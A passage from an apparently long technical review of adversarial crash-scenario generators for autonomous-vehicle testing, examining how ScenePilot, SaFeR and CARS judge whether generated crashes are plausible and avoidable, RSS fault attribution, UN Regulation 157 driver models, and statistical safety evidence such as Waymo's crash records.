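| PPO | Four numbers | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Ruan and colleagues emphasise that the average crash rate rises from 38 per cent with KING to 49 per cent with ScenePilot, and conclude that their method remains effective against more capable systems. Within that average, Autopilot, AIM-BEV and TransFuser crashed in 11 to 16 per cent of ScenePilot's situations, and the four-number policies in 57 to 88 per cent. Against Autopilot, which it was trained to defeat in this experiment, ScenePilot caused only two more crashes per hundred situations than KING.

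However, these low rates are some of the best evidence in the paper that the crashes were avoidable. SAC crashed in 79 of the 100 situations and Autopilot in 11, so in at least 68 situations SAC crashed and Autopilot did not. This evidence doesn't depend on σ, but it is incomplete, because Autopilot may have reached the junction earlier or later and never faced the same danger.

Extra traffic made little difference to the collision rate. When Ruan and colleagues added 30 or 50 ordinary vehicles to the left-turn situations from the main experiment, the average rate for the three four-number policies rose from 0.89 to 0.91.

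### Leaving out one of the signals

To test whether ScenePilot needs both signals, Ruan and colleagues trained two reduced versions on the red-light and right-turn situations. Both were trained to shorten the time to collision, but one had to keep φ below 1 and the other had to keep σ at zero or above.

| Version | Collision rate, red light | Collision rate, right turn | Coverage, red light | Coverage, right turn |
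|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on φ only | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.096 | 0.183 |
| Limit on σ only | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.084 | 0.133 |
| Full ScenePilot | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.209 | 0.351 |

The poor result with φ alone is not very surprising, because a limit that keeps the estimated risk below 1 steers the generator away from situations where a crash is certain. The experiment does not show how much the frame-by-frame switch and the sequence of thresholds each contribute, because neither reduced version removes only one of them.

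Ruan and colleagues use coverage to measure variety. They divide all combinations of φ and σ between 0 and 1 into 1,600 cells and calculate the share that contain at least one frame with a positive σ from a run that ended in a crash. The full version fills about twice as many cells as the better of the two reduced ones. Because frames from runs without a crash do not count, a generator can fill more cells simply by causing more crashes. Two quite different manoeuvres can also fall in the same cell if their risk and feasibility match.

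### Retraining the driving policy

If the crashes reveal weaknesses that a policy can correct, training on them should help. Ruan and colleagues retrained SAC separately for each situation type, using the dangerous runs from the first eight routes. They tested each retrained version on about 40 runs of that type from the other two routes, pooled from both generators. They repeated the experiment with ChatScene's runs as the training data.

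| Situation type | Before retraining | After ChatScene | After ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on a straight road | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Obstacle during a turn | 0.850 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| Lane change | 0.775 | 0.550 | 0.125 |
| Overtaking | 0.940 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Red-light running | 0.750 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| Unprotected left turn | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.075 |
| Right turn | 0.850 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
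| Crossing negotiation | 0.860 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.854 | 0.134 | 0.072 |

Training on either set of runs removed most of the collisions. ScenePilot's lower average comes mainly from lane changes and left turns. Over the other six types, the average is 2.1 per cent after training on ChatScene's runs and 6.3 per cent after training on ScenePilot's.

ChatScene did better in both obstacle situations, by about six crashes out of 40 in each. Ruan and colleagues do not explain why. ChatScene has five written situations per type, which may have given the policy more varied behaviour to learn from. Its published examples include a pedestrian who comes out of a driveway, stops, then walks on diagonally, and a cyclist who dismounts in the middle of a junction.

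A policy also has an advantage on test runs from the generator it was trained with. Half of the 40 test runs probably come from ScenePilot and half from ChatScene, since ten runs per route from each would give that total. In their experiment, with about 100 test runs per type from five generators, Zhang and colleagues reduced SAC's collision rate from 0.559 to 0.043. Their method left more collisions in the later test, but the policy also started from a much higher rate there.

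The procedure probably makes both methods look better than they are. Ruan and colleagues saved several versions of each retrained policy and reported the one with the lowest collision rate. They appear to have chosen it using the test runs, in which case the policy would do somewhat worse on new runs.

The other feature is a rule, taken from ChatScene, that a version must complete more than 30 per cent of the route. The rule is meant to exclude policies that have trained for too long and learned to avoid crashes by stopping. But the danger typically arises after the first 30 per cent, so a car could satisfy the rule and then stop before reaching the danger. The reported results for the retrained policies include only collision rates and overall scores, not how far each car drove.

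Each retrained policy faced only one type of situation, so it could also have learned a habit that suits that type, such as approaching junctions slowly. With four inputs, it can hardly have learned to watch for cross traffic. A harder test would be to retrain a single policy on all eight types and then check how it drives in ordinary traffic.

### Were the crashes avoidable?

Ruan and colleagues' direct evidence that ScenePilot's crashes were avoidable is that a much lower share of the frames before its collisions had a negative σ than before ChatScene's. They left out the last 0.8 seconds before each collision, when they consider it unavoidable.

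ScenePilot was trained to keep σ high and ChatScene was not, so the result shows that the training worked, not that σ identifies avoidable crashes correctly. If σ is wrong about a kind of situation, as it can be for crossing cars that would miss each other, ScenePilot learns to satisfy the faulty score and then does better in the comparison because of it.

Leaving out a fixed 0.8 seconds is also a problem because the time during which a crash is unavoidable depends on speed. A car heading for a stationary obstacle at speed v can no longer stop in time once it is less than v/(2b) seconds away, where b is its braking rate. At the score's braking rate of 3 m/s², this is 0.8 seconds at 4.8 m/s (17 km/h) but 2.5 seconds at 15 m/s. A fast crash therefore adds more negative frames than a slow one, even if the policy had plenty of time to brake beforehand. If ChatScene's crashes happened at higher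 speeds, that alone would increase its share of negative frames.

The exclusion can also hide the unfair crashes that the comparison is supposed to find. For example, a car may drive normally in the next lane and then swerve into the ego vehicle 0.7 seconds before impact. The ego vehicle could not have avoided this crash, but every frame after the swerve falls within the excluded period. It would be better to check, for each crash, whether the ego vehicle could still have avoided it after the danger became visible.

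Testing whether a crash was avoidable requires replaying it with a different driver in the ego vehicle, as Xiao and colleagues did for STRIVE and Bezier-CAT. Their main reference driver avoided 88.7 per cent of the crashes from their own generator, and only 2.2 per cent were unavoidable for all three reference drivers they tried.

The replacement driver must not react before it could have noticed anything. Zeng and colleagues included a reaction delay in such a replay, and braking in the lane still prevented a collision in all 284 scenarios that had passed their other checks. None required braking harder than 2.0 m/s². The programs that checked whether those scenarios were valid shared no code with the specification that produced them.

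A check of ScenePilot would need both of these elements, along with realistic braking rates and a driver that can steer, since some crashes are avoidable only by swerving. It should cover all 800 selected runs and not use σ to decide the outcome. It would also have to test ChatScene's runs the same way, because the claim is that ScenePilot's crashes are avoidable more often than ChatScene's.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent check, a replication or a follow-up study of ScenePilot. The closest thing is a rough check of ChatScene, one of the generators in the highway tests by Ghazal and colleagues. The share of ChatScene's crashes that they classed as avoidable rose from 24 to 79 per cent when they lowered the tested car's target speed by a fifth. The result therefore depends heavily on how fast the car drives, and neither figure can be carried over to the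 SafeBench routes.

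## Other tests of whether a generated scenario is plausible and fair

ScenePilot's feasibility score compares distances. Other researchers limit how a simulated vehicle may move, replace the ego vehicle's driver, or check which driver broke a rule.

### Could a vehicle move that way?

In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner use recorded driving as the standard. They trained a generator on about 44,600 manoeuvres from German motorways, in which a nearby car cuts into the ego vehicle's lane, leaves it or crosses it. They then checked the generated trajectories against these limits:

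- **Friction.** Longitudinal and lateral acceleration together may not exceed 0.8 g, roughly what tyres can provide on dry asphalt.
- **Lateral acceleration.** It may not exceed 3 m/s², a limit for comfortable motorway driving.
- **Lateral jerk.** It may not exceed 5 m/s³, a limit from an ISO standard.

Only the friction limit comes from physics. A car can exceed the other two, so a movement that breaks them is harsh but not necessarily impossible.

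Real drivers sometimes break these limits too, so Mammen and colleagues subtract the pass rate of recorded trajectories from that of generated ones. A result near zero means the generated trajectories break the limits about as often as the traffic the generator learned from. For five of the six manoeuvre types, the difference was within about five percentage points. For cars crossing the ego vehicle's lane to the left, the pass rate fell from 84.3 per cent in the recorded trajectories to 74.5 per cent in the generated ones, mainly because of jerk. The training data contained few examples of that manoeuvre.

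For recorded cut-ins to the left, the pass rates for the three separate limits imply that at least 99.3 per cent of trajectories meet all three, but the published overall rate is 95.9 per cent. The overall rate must therefore include two further checks, on longitudinal acceleration and lateral speed, whose limits the paper does not list with the others.

Some of the recordings also look doubtful. About 10 per cent of recorded crossings to the right break the friction limit, although nearly 99 per cent stay within the lateral limit. If these recordings are accurate, about one driver in eleven accelerated or braked at more than 7 m/s² while crossing lanes on a motorway. Measurement noise seems a likelier explanation. Xiao and colleagues warn that calculating jerk from positions recorded ten times a second amplifies noise about a thousandfold, so that even smooth motion can appear to have a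 jerk of 20 m/s³. They therefore smooth the positions before calculating jerk.

Mammen and colleagues also tried three other simple generators. One was a generative adversarial network, which learns by trying to fool a second network that tells real data from fake. Its traffic came second of the four on a score for how closely the overall spread of speeds, accelerations and movements matches real driving. Yet only 5 to 13 per cent of its trajectories passed the motion checks, depending on the manoeuvre. Traffic can look right on average while almost every vehicle in it moves too abruptly. (The models were deliberately basic, so these figures illustrate the check and do not rank the methods.)

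A pass rate also does not show how badly a vehicle fails. Xiao and colleagues set limits of 7 m/s² for longitudinal acceleration, 12.65 m/s³ for longitudinal jerk and 3 m/s² for lateral acceleration. The peak longitudinal acceleration of STRIVE's adversarial vehicles averaged 6.1 m/s², which is within the limit, so they failed on other measures. The average peak for Bezier-CAT was 28.9 m/s², almost 3 g, which no ordinary car can reach.

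*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds limits into the generator instead of checking scenarios afterwards. Its adversarial vehicle chooses from 3,969 moves, each combining an acceleration of up to 5 m/s² in either direction with a turning rate of up to 1.5 radians per second. Some of these moves are still impossible, because at 10 m/s the fastest turn would need a lateral acceleration of 15 m/s², about twice what tyres can provide on dry asphalt.

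A second restriction keeps the adversarial vehicle's motion sensible by limiting it to the 20 moves that a network trained on recorded traffic ranks as most likely. When Cui and colleagues allowed 100 moves, their measure of the difference between generated and recorded speeds more than tripled.

### Learning where a collision is still avoidable

SaFeR also tries to keep the ego vehicle within the largest feasible region, the set of all states from which at least one way of driving avoids a collision.

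Cui and colleagues define the region with a penalty, h, which is −1 while the two vehicles are more than 0.3 metres apart and 16 when they are closer. The value of a state s is then:

V(s) = the minimum, over all driving policies, of the maximum of h from now on

This definition takes the worst moment that would follow from each policy, then selects the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If V is zero or less, some policy keeps the vehicles apart. Unlike the feasibility score σ, this definition covers steering, timing and any combination of the two, and needs no separate formula for each direction.

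Nobody can try every policy, so a neural network estimates V from 300,000 stored samples of simulated traffic. Cui and colleagues took this learning method from FREA, the generator whose region, according to Ruan and colleagues, reflects one controller. The method trains two estimates together. Q(s, a) is the worst penalty to come if the ego vehicle takes action a now and then drives as well as possible. V(s) should be the lowest Q among the available actions. Training approximates this by pulling V towards the lower Q values with a weight of 0.8 and towards the higher ones with a weight of 0.2.

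With these weights, V can end up far from the minimum. Suppose that half the recorded actions in a state lead to a collision, with a Q of 16, and half avoid it, with a Q of −1. The true value is −1, because a good driver would choose an action that avoids the collision. Training instead settles where 0.2 × (16 − V) = 0.8 × (V + 1), which gives V = 2.4, so the state counts as hopeless. V falls to zero only if 80 per cent of the recorded actions avoid the collision. A real network will not follow this arithmetic exactly, but the learned region is probably much smaller than the largest feasible one.

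The region also depends on which system was driving the ego vehicle when the data were collected. Cui and colleagues point out that if the ego vehicle follows a fixed policy, its runs show only part of the largest feasible region. Learning from individual stored actions reduces this problem, because the network can combine the best parts of different runs. But only two driving systems controlled the ego vehicle in the stored data, so if neither ever swerved hard, the network could not learn from them that a hard swerve works.

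Twice a second, SaFeR checks the 20 most likely moves. Among those that keep V at zero or below, it picks the one that brings the adversarial vehicle closest to the ego vehicle. If V would exceed zero for all 20, it picks the move with the lowest V. SaFeR can therefore reject a move before making it, whereas ScenePilot only learns from breaches after they happen.

In the first stage of the evaluation, the ego vehicle repeated its recorded path without reacting, to measure how often the adversarial vehicle created a collision. In the second, a planner called DiffusionPlanner controlled the ego vehicle, and the solution rate is how often the planner avoided a crash. The table gives results for 1,000 scenarios from each of two collections of recorded traffic.

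| Generator | Collision rate, Waymo | Solution rate, Waymo | Collision rate, nuPlan | Solution rate, nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREA | 0.536 | 0.719 | 0.590 | 0.691 |
| ADV-BMT | 0.915 | 0.324 | 0.877 | 0.310 |
| SaFeR | 0.761 | 0.865 | 0.757 | 0.801 |
| SaFeR without the feasibility limit | 0.827 | 0.527 | – | – |

The last row is good evidence that the feasibility limit is useful, since removing it lowered the solution rate by 34 percentage points and raised the collision rate by less than 7. But Cui and colleagues go too far when they conclude that most of ADV-BMT's collisions are theoretically unavoidable. DiffusionPlanner failed to avoid them, but a better driver might have succeeded. DiffusionPlanner also drove the ego vehicle in a third of SaFeR's training data, which may have helped SaFeR in this comparison.

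### The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157

A regulator needs a standard that does not depend on a trained network. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, uses a competent human driver as its standard. It applies the driver models described earlier to separate preventable crashes from unpreventable ones. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, an automated car can only reduce the severity of an unpreventable crash. The regulation at first applied only up to 60 km/h. An amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes.

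The regulation contains more than one version of this driver. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes a simple version that, once the time to collision drops below a speed-dependent threshold, waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The "careful and competent" driver first lifts off the accelerator, which slows the car at 0.4 m/s², and then brakes at up to 7.59 m/s². The braking builds up at 12.65 m/s³, reaching its maximum in about 0.6 seconds.

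Xiao and colleagues use the Fuzzy Safety Model as their main reference and give its formulas. With v₁ as the follower's speed and v₂ as the leader's, the model calculates two distances:

d(safe) = 0.75v₁ + v₁²/(2 × 4) − v₂²/(2 × 7) + 2

d(unsafe) = 0.75v₁ + v₁²/(2 × 6) − v₂²/(2 × 7)

Both distances have the form of the RSS distance, with a response time of 0.75 seconds and no acceleration during that time. In the first, the follower brakes comfortably at 4 m/s², and in the second it brakes as hard as it can, at 6 m/s². The leader brakes at 7 m/s² in both. As the gap shrinks from the first distance to the second, the driver's braking rises gradually from zero to 4 m/s². The driver brakes harder than 4 m/s² only when a collision is close even if the leader keeps its speed.

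Suppose the follower travels at 25 m/s and the leader at 20 m/s. The formulas give distances of 70.3 and 42.3 metres. The model also subtracts 2 metres from the measured gap, so the fuzzy driver starts braking at 72 metres and reaches 4 m/s² at 44 metres. With Intel's values, RSS has a safe distance of 103 metres and requires braking at 4 m/s² or more once the response time is over. In this example, RSS responds earlier than the fuzzy driver but requires at least 4 m/s² immediately after the response time, whereas the fuzzy driver builds up to it gradually.

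The fuzzy driver also checks whether a car in the next lane is a threat. In Xiao and colleagues' published version, it reacts only to a slower car ahead that is moving sideways fast enough to reach its lane before the ego vehicle has passed. Taken literally, this rule means the driver would never brake for a car already in its own lane, since that car is no longer moving sideways. The software presumably handles this case separately.

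Published comparisons do not agree on which reference is strictest. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) compares RSS with several of these models in cut-ins. It describes the careful human driver as braking early and too cautiously even when the two speeds are close, and Regulation 157's own rule as limited at high speed. Xiao and colleagues replayed 408 crashes with three references. The Japanese version of the careful driver avoided 79.7 per cent of them, the fuzzy driver 88.7 per cent and RSS 97.1 per cent. Both results could be right, because a model that brakes early in a mild cut-in may still fail to avoid a crash in a severe one.

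*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) reduces the fuzzy model to a verdict of safe or unsafe, which makes it easier to compare with other measures but removes the gradual response that sets it apart. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead uses simulation to estimate how likely a skilled, attentive driver is to fail. This suits borderline cases better than a yes-or-no verdict, but the estimate depends on the driver model, which the paper lists as a topic for further work.

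### Using RSS to find fault

A careful driver can often avoid a crash that somebody else caused. To look for the ego vehicle's own mistakes, Corso and colleagues counted the time steps in which it broke the RSS rules. They gave the full reward only for crashes with enough such time steps.

Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero, because the simulated car had no built-in delay, and the minimum braking to 0.7 g. By this strict standard, a car in a longitudinally dangerous situation behaved improperly whenever it braked at less than 6.9 m/s². They warn that the choice of values affects which failures the search finds.

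For runs that end without a qualifying crash, the penalty now uses the fraction of improper steps in place of the distance between car and pedestrian. This should guide the search towards improper driving even before it finds a crash. However, the printed formula subtracts more when a larger fraction of steps is improper, which would have the opposite effect. The sign is probably a misprint, because the trained generator did find improper driving.

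Corso and colleagues' other remedy was to reward crashes that differ from those already found. In the scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, pedestrians had caused all 25 failures. With this reward, pedestrians caused 15, the car caused 4, and 6 were between the two cars. Rewarding variety alone therefore did not remove most of the uninformative crashes. They left combining the two rewards to future work.

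*Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) uses RSS to sort tests after they are run. It expresses the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that must hold over time. A monitor then gives each run a score that is negative if the ego vehicle broke a rule, and lower the more clearly it did so.

One study generated 1,000 random ten-second runs on a three-lane motorway, with two other cars manoeuvring at random. It compared RSS with a simple rule that the ego vehicle must not come too close to the other cars.

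| | Kept the plain rule | Broke the plain rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept the RSS rules** | 387 | 384 |
| **Broke the RSS rules** | 19 | 210 |

Hekmatnejad and colleagues would discard the 384 runs as meaningless and add the 19 runs in which the ego vehicle drove improperly without coming too close to anything. The monitor also identifies the rule that the ego vehicle broke most clearly. In 135 of the 229 violations, that rule limited the ego vehicle's own lateral speed or acceleration, so engineers can start there.

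In a search for runs that broke the RSS rules, 58 of 350 runs (17 per cent) did so, compared with 23 per cent of runs sampled at random. This experiment therefore gives no sign that the search helped.

Their parameter values, which they chose only for demonstration, also weaken the test. The follower must brake at 4 m/s² or more, while the leader brakes at no more than 2.5 m/s². The original RSS formula fails in this case. For two cars at 25 m/s, it gives a safe distance of zero, so the ego vehicle could drive bumper to bumper without the longitudinal distance ever counting as unsafe. The corrected formula gives 5 metres.

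A more general objection to discarding the 384 runs is that the ego vehicle may have been able to prevent a crash even if it kept the RSS rules. If another car cuts in too close, the basic rules require only that the ego vehicle not steer towards it, even when braking would easily prevent the crash.

### Attribution in CARS

Xiao and colleagues' generator, CARS (Context-Aware, Responsibility-attributed Scenario generation), scores the surrounding vehicles at every step on 13 measurements, such as distance, closing speed and heading, and makes the highest scorer the adversarial vehicle. Another vehicle replaces it only after scoring highest for five steps in a row, which happened in 12 to 16 per cent of runs. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a likely sequence of movements, controls the adversarial vehicle. Further training rewards the model when that vehicle closes in on the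 ego vehicle and hits it.

Xiao and colleagues attribute a crash to the ego vehicle if the fuzzy driver avoids it in the replay described earlier. In urban traffic, 362 of the 408 crashes generated by CARS (88.7 per cent) were attributable to the ego vehicle. The next best generator, SafeSim, reached 44.8 per cent, though that figure appears to be based on only about 29 crashes. When CARS was tested against two other planners, 86 to 88 per cent of crashes were attributable. Without retraining, it reached 76.4 per cent on Chinese motorways and 57.5 per cent at a German roundabout, where a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a crash.

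Xiao and colleagues present attribution as part of what CARS optimises, but their published reward has no term for the reference driver. Its terms are progress towards the ego vehicle, lateral closeness, lateral closing, a collision bonus and a time penalty. The high share of attributable crashes must therefore be an indirect effect, probably because the reward is higher for a long, steady approach, which gives a careful driver time to brake.

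Besides its abrupt response, RSS had drawbacks as the main reference because it is not the standard in the regulation and provides no scale of difficulty. The fuzzy driver's braking provides such a scale, on which 36 per cent of the attributable crashes were easy to avoid, 57 per cent medium and 7 per cent hard. CARS would have scored higher with RSS as the main reference. In 73.8 per cent of the crashes, the ego vehicle should have avoided the collision under all three references.

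The avoidable share of 88.7 per cent may include some unavoidable crashes in which the ego vehicle braked late, because the replay can exceed the fuzzy driver's braking limit. The replay takes the speed the ego vehicle originally had at each moment and subtracts the fuzzy driver's braking from it. If the ego vehicle had already braked at 4 m/s² and the fuzzy driver adds 6 m/s², the replayed car slows at 10 m/s², more than tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.8 allow. Xiao and colleagues argue that 88.7 per cent is a lower bound, because a driver who could also steer might have avoided more crashes, but this would be right only if the replay kept to the braking limit.

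*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses "attribution" in yet another sense, to mean making sure that one designated vehicle, and no other, hits the ego vehicle.

### One cut-in, three verdicts

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s when a car in the next lane moves in front of it at 20 m/s. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 2 metres. The lane change takes three seconds, with a lateral acceleration that rises and falls smoothly. The other car enters the ego vehicle's path 15 metres ahead and stays at 20 m/s. The ego vehicle keeps its speed for another 2.5 seconds, then brakes at 6 m/s² and comes within 42 centimetres of the other car. If it had braked a tenth of a second later, they would have touched.

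The other car's lateral acceleration peaks at 2.4 m/s² and its lateral jerk at 5.1 m/s³. The scenario therefore narrowly fails the motion check by Mammen and colleagues, although many drivers could make this lane change. It passes the check by Xiao and colleagues, which does not limit lateral jerk.

The fuzzy driver avoids a collision easily. Even if it reacts only when the other car enters its path, the gap shrinks by 3.75 metres before it brakes and by another 3.9 metres while it brakes at 4 m/s², leaving more than 7 metres. If the ego vehicle had crashed, Xiao and colleagues would have held it responsible.

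Under the basic RSS rules with Intel's values, the other car is at fault. The safe distance is 103 metres, so the longitudinal distance was already unsafe before the lane change began, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues forbid this kind of reckless cut-in. The ego vehicle only had to keep straight, and it did. But under the 2017 duty of minimal evasive effort, it would share responsibility for a crash, because it had one second to start braking and took 2.5 seconds.

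The basic verdict is reversed under the values that Corso and colleagues used. With zero response time and equal braking, the safe longitudinal distance is only 16.4 metres. The lateral distance becomes unsafe before the gap shrinks to that length, so the ego vehicle is at fault for not braking at once when the longitudinal distance also becomes unsafe.

Small changes to the scenario produce other combinations. The table uses the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, the fuzzy driver, and the basic RSS rules with Intel's values.

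| Cut-in | Within the jerk limit? | Would the fuzzy driver avoid a crash? | Does the ego vehicle break the RSS rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-second lane change at 20 m/s, 15 m ahead | No | Yes | No |
| The same, but over four seconds | Yes | Yes | No |
| Four seconds, at 10 m/s, 4 m ahead | Yes | No | No |
| Four seconds, at 20 m/s, 110 m ahead, and the ego vehicle never brakes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

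In the third case, even a fuzzy driver who reacted to the first sideways movement would need about 22 metres once its brakes came on, but would have only 20.6. Only the fourth case would pass a filter that required plausible motion, an avoidable crash and a broken rule. The filter would discard the second case, even though it shows that the ego vehicle takes 2.5 seconds to brake for a car in its path.

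## What RSS can contribute to showing that an autonomous vehicle is safe

Before a company lets a car drive itself among other people, it has to convince somebody that the car is safe enough. Engineers call the evidence and argument for the car's safety "assurance". RSS can supply part of it, because its theorem rules out certain crashes whenever its assumptions hold. Mobileye goes further and argues that no realistic amount of test driving could show that a car is safe enough, so planning needs a formal model.

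### Thirty billion miles

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the risk of human driving at one death per million hours. They assume society will want machines to be a thousand times safer, or one death per billion hours. They took this figure from air bags and aviation. In aviation, they write, it is the probability that an aircraft's wing spontaneously comes off in mid-air. An American driver spends less than 300 hours a year on the road and would need more than three million years to drive a billion hours.

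At an average of 30 miles per hour, a billion hours of driving is 30 billion miles. If engineers then changed one line of the planning software, they would have to drive those miles again, because the change might have introduced a new fault.

A car that is not safe enough can finish a test without an accident, just like a car that never crashes. Let p be the probability of an accident in one hour of driving, and suppose the car drives for 1/p hours. If the hours are independent, the chance of no accident is (1 − p)^(1/p). For small p, 1 − p is at least e^(−2p), so this chance is at least e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent.

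The true chance is about 37 per cent, which is higher than this bound, so even 30 billion miles without a death would be weak evidence. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one death per billion hours would require three times that distance, 90 billion miles, without a death.

The mathematics is right, but the distance required depends on the level of safety being tested. Showing with the same confidence that a car is no deadlier than a human driver takes about 90 million miles without a death, and one robotaxi fleet has already driven three times that distance. Comparing injury rates takes even less driving, because injuries are much more common than deaths.

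Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would probably reply that minor events may not predict deaths. They make this argument about disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over because the car has made a dangerous decision. These near-accidents may have little to do with the rare, difficult cases, and a company can keep their number low by testing on quiet roads.

"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" argues that test mileage must be collected again after every software change. This is strictly true, and a formal model helps with the problem. If a small piece of checking software enforces RSS, engineers can rewrite the rest of the planner and the safety proof still applies.

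A formal model doesn't remove the need for statistics, though. Suppose that once in every ten million hours the car ahead brakes harder than the model assumes and somebody dies as a result. The autonomous vehicle then misses the billion-hour target by a factor of a hundred, even if the proof is correct. Engineers therefore have to measure how often each assumption fails. This is easier than counting deaths, because they can study how hard people brake in any recorded traffic without waiting for a crash.

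### What crash records can show

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the distance its cars travel without a human driver. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used these figures in *Rise of the machines* to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same cities. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

The main difficulty for Teoh and colleagues was that robotaxi companies had to report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. They therefore read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company's fame. Of 736 incidents involving several companies, 159 met or might have met this standard. In 64 of those, a Waymo car was driving with nobody at the wheel.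 Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles this way by the end of 2024.

| Kind of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| Causing non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89% lower) |
| Running into the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
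| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower (41% to 74% lower) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |

The overall rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Waymo's mileage is spread differently across the four cities from that of human drivers, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove only changes the overall reduction from 68 to 67 per cent.

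This is strong evidence that the fleet crashed less often than the human drivers around it. The comparison excludes motorways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human driver. Even so, almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, so its cars may have spent more time on slow streets. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than that of humans does not by itself make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

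In the study, the absence of fatal crashes is only weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. Human drivers had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have 1.1 in the study period. They had none, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of also having none.

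Longer records are more informative. By June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers. Cyclists were hurt in 9 crashes, compared with an expected 65. Waymo puts the reduction for injuries of any kind at 82 per cent. It raised the human figure to allow for unreported crashes, and without that adjustment the reduction would be about 74 per cent. The company lists the crash reports it used by number, so other researchers can check its results.

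At the rate for human drivers, 271 million miles would result in about six fatal crashes, which is enough to begin a comparison. The billion-hour target would require 110 times as many miles. Waymo would take about 200 years to reach it at its average pace since the end of 2024.

Crash records also come too late to inform the decision to launch. Waymo treats its record as a check after the fact and relies on a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. Crash totals also don't show which part of the system prevented the crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the car in front twice, when human drivers would have done so about 22 times. Either longer following distances or never being distracted by a phone would produce that result.

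### When the sensors are wrong

RSS does not cover perception, where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dangerous mistake. A "miss" makes a dangerous situation look safe, while a "ghost" makes a safe one look dangerous. A ghost can be dangerous if the car brakes hard at speed with another vehicle close behind.

A small error in locating another vehicle can determine whether a car has to stop. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and there is a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking immediately at 3 m/s² or more if that vehicle is in its lane, but it can carry on if the vehicle is 5 metres to the side. An error of 5 metres is only 3.3 per cent of the distance to the vehicle.

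Testing the sensors for more than a billion hours would be as unrealistic as testing the whole car for that long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using three separate sensing systems, each based on a different technology, and going by the majority. The car then misses a danger only if at least two systems miss it. If their chances of a miss in an hour are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance of a combined miss is at most:

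c(p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃)

The factor c accounts for systems that tend to fail together, and it is 1 if their failures are independent. If each system misses a danger once in 100,000 hours, the combined rate is at most 3c in ten billion hours. That meets the target if c is no more than about 3.3. Engineers would need around 100,000 hours of recorded driving, or 3 million miles, which is a reasonable amount.

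Whether the combined rate meets the target now depends on c. Suppose that for each pair of systems, one miss in a hundred by either system coincides with a miss by the other, perhaps because heavy rain affects both. Then c is 1,000, and the combined rate can be 300 times the target. A recording of 100,000 hours would probably not contain any such coincidence, since the expected number is 0.03. To confirm directly that c is small enough, engineers would still have to observe events that happen less than once in a billion hours, as they would have had to at the start.

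Using different technologies surely makes joint failures rarer, and engineers can look for their causes, for example by testing in rain and low sun. But the figure for the whole car then rests partly on engineering judgement.

### People who break the assumptions

The theorem holds only if pedestrians follow the rules too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues limit how quickly a pedestrian may change direction and assume that in an emergency the person continues in a straight line after the response time. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street, where cars must be cautious, but on some roads with a pavement a car need not allow for someone suddenly running out.

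Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) and a small child or a dog runs off the pavement 40 metres ahead. With Intel's values the safe distance is 54 metres, so the distance was already unsafe when the child or dog entered the road, and under the basic rules the car is not responsible if it hits them. But the car can stop in about 19 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second, so the duty to avoid a crash where possible matters much more here than responsibility.

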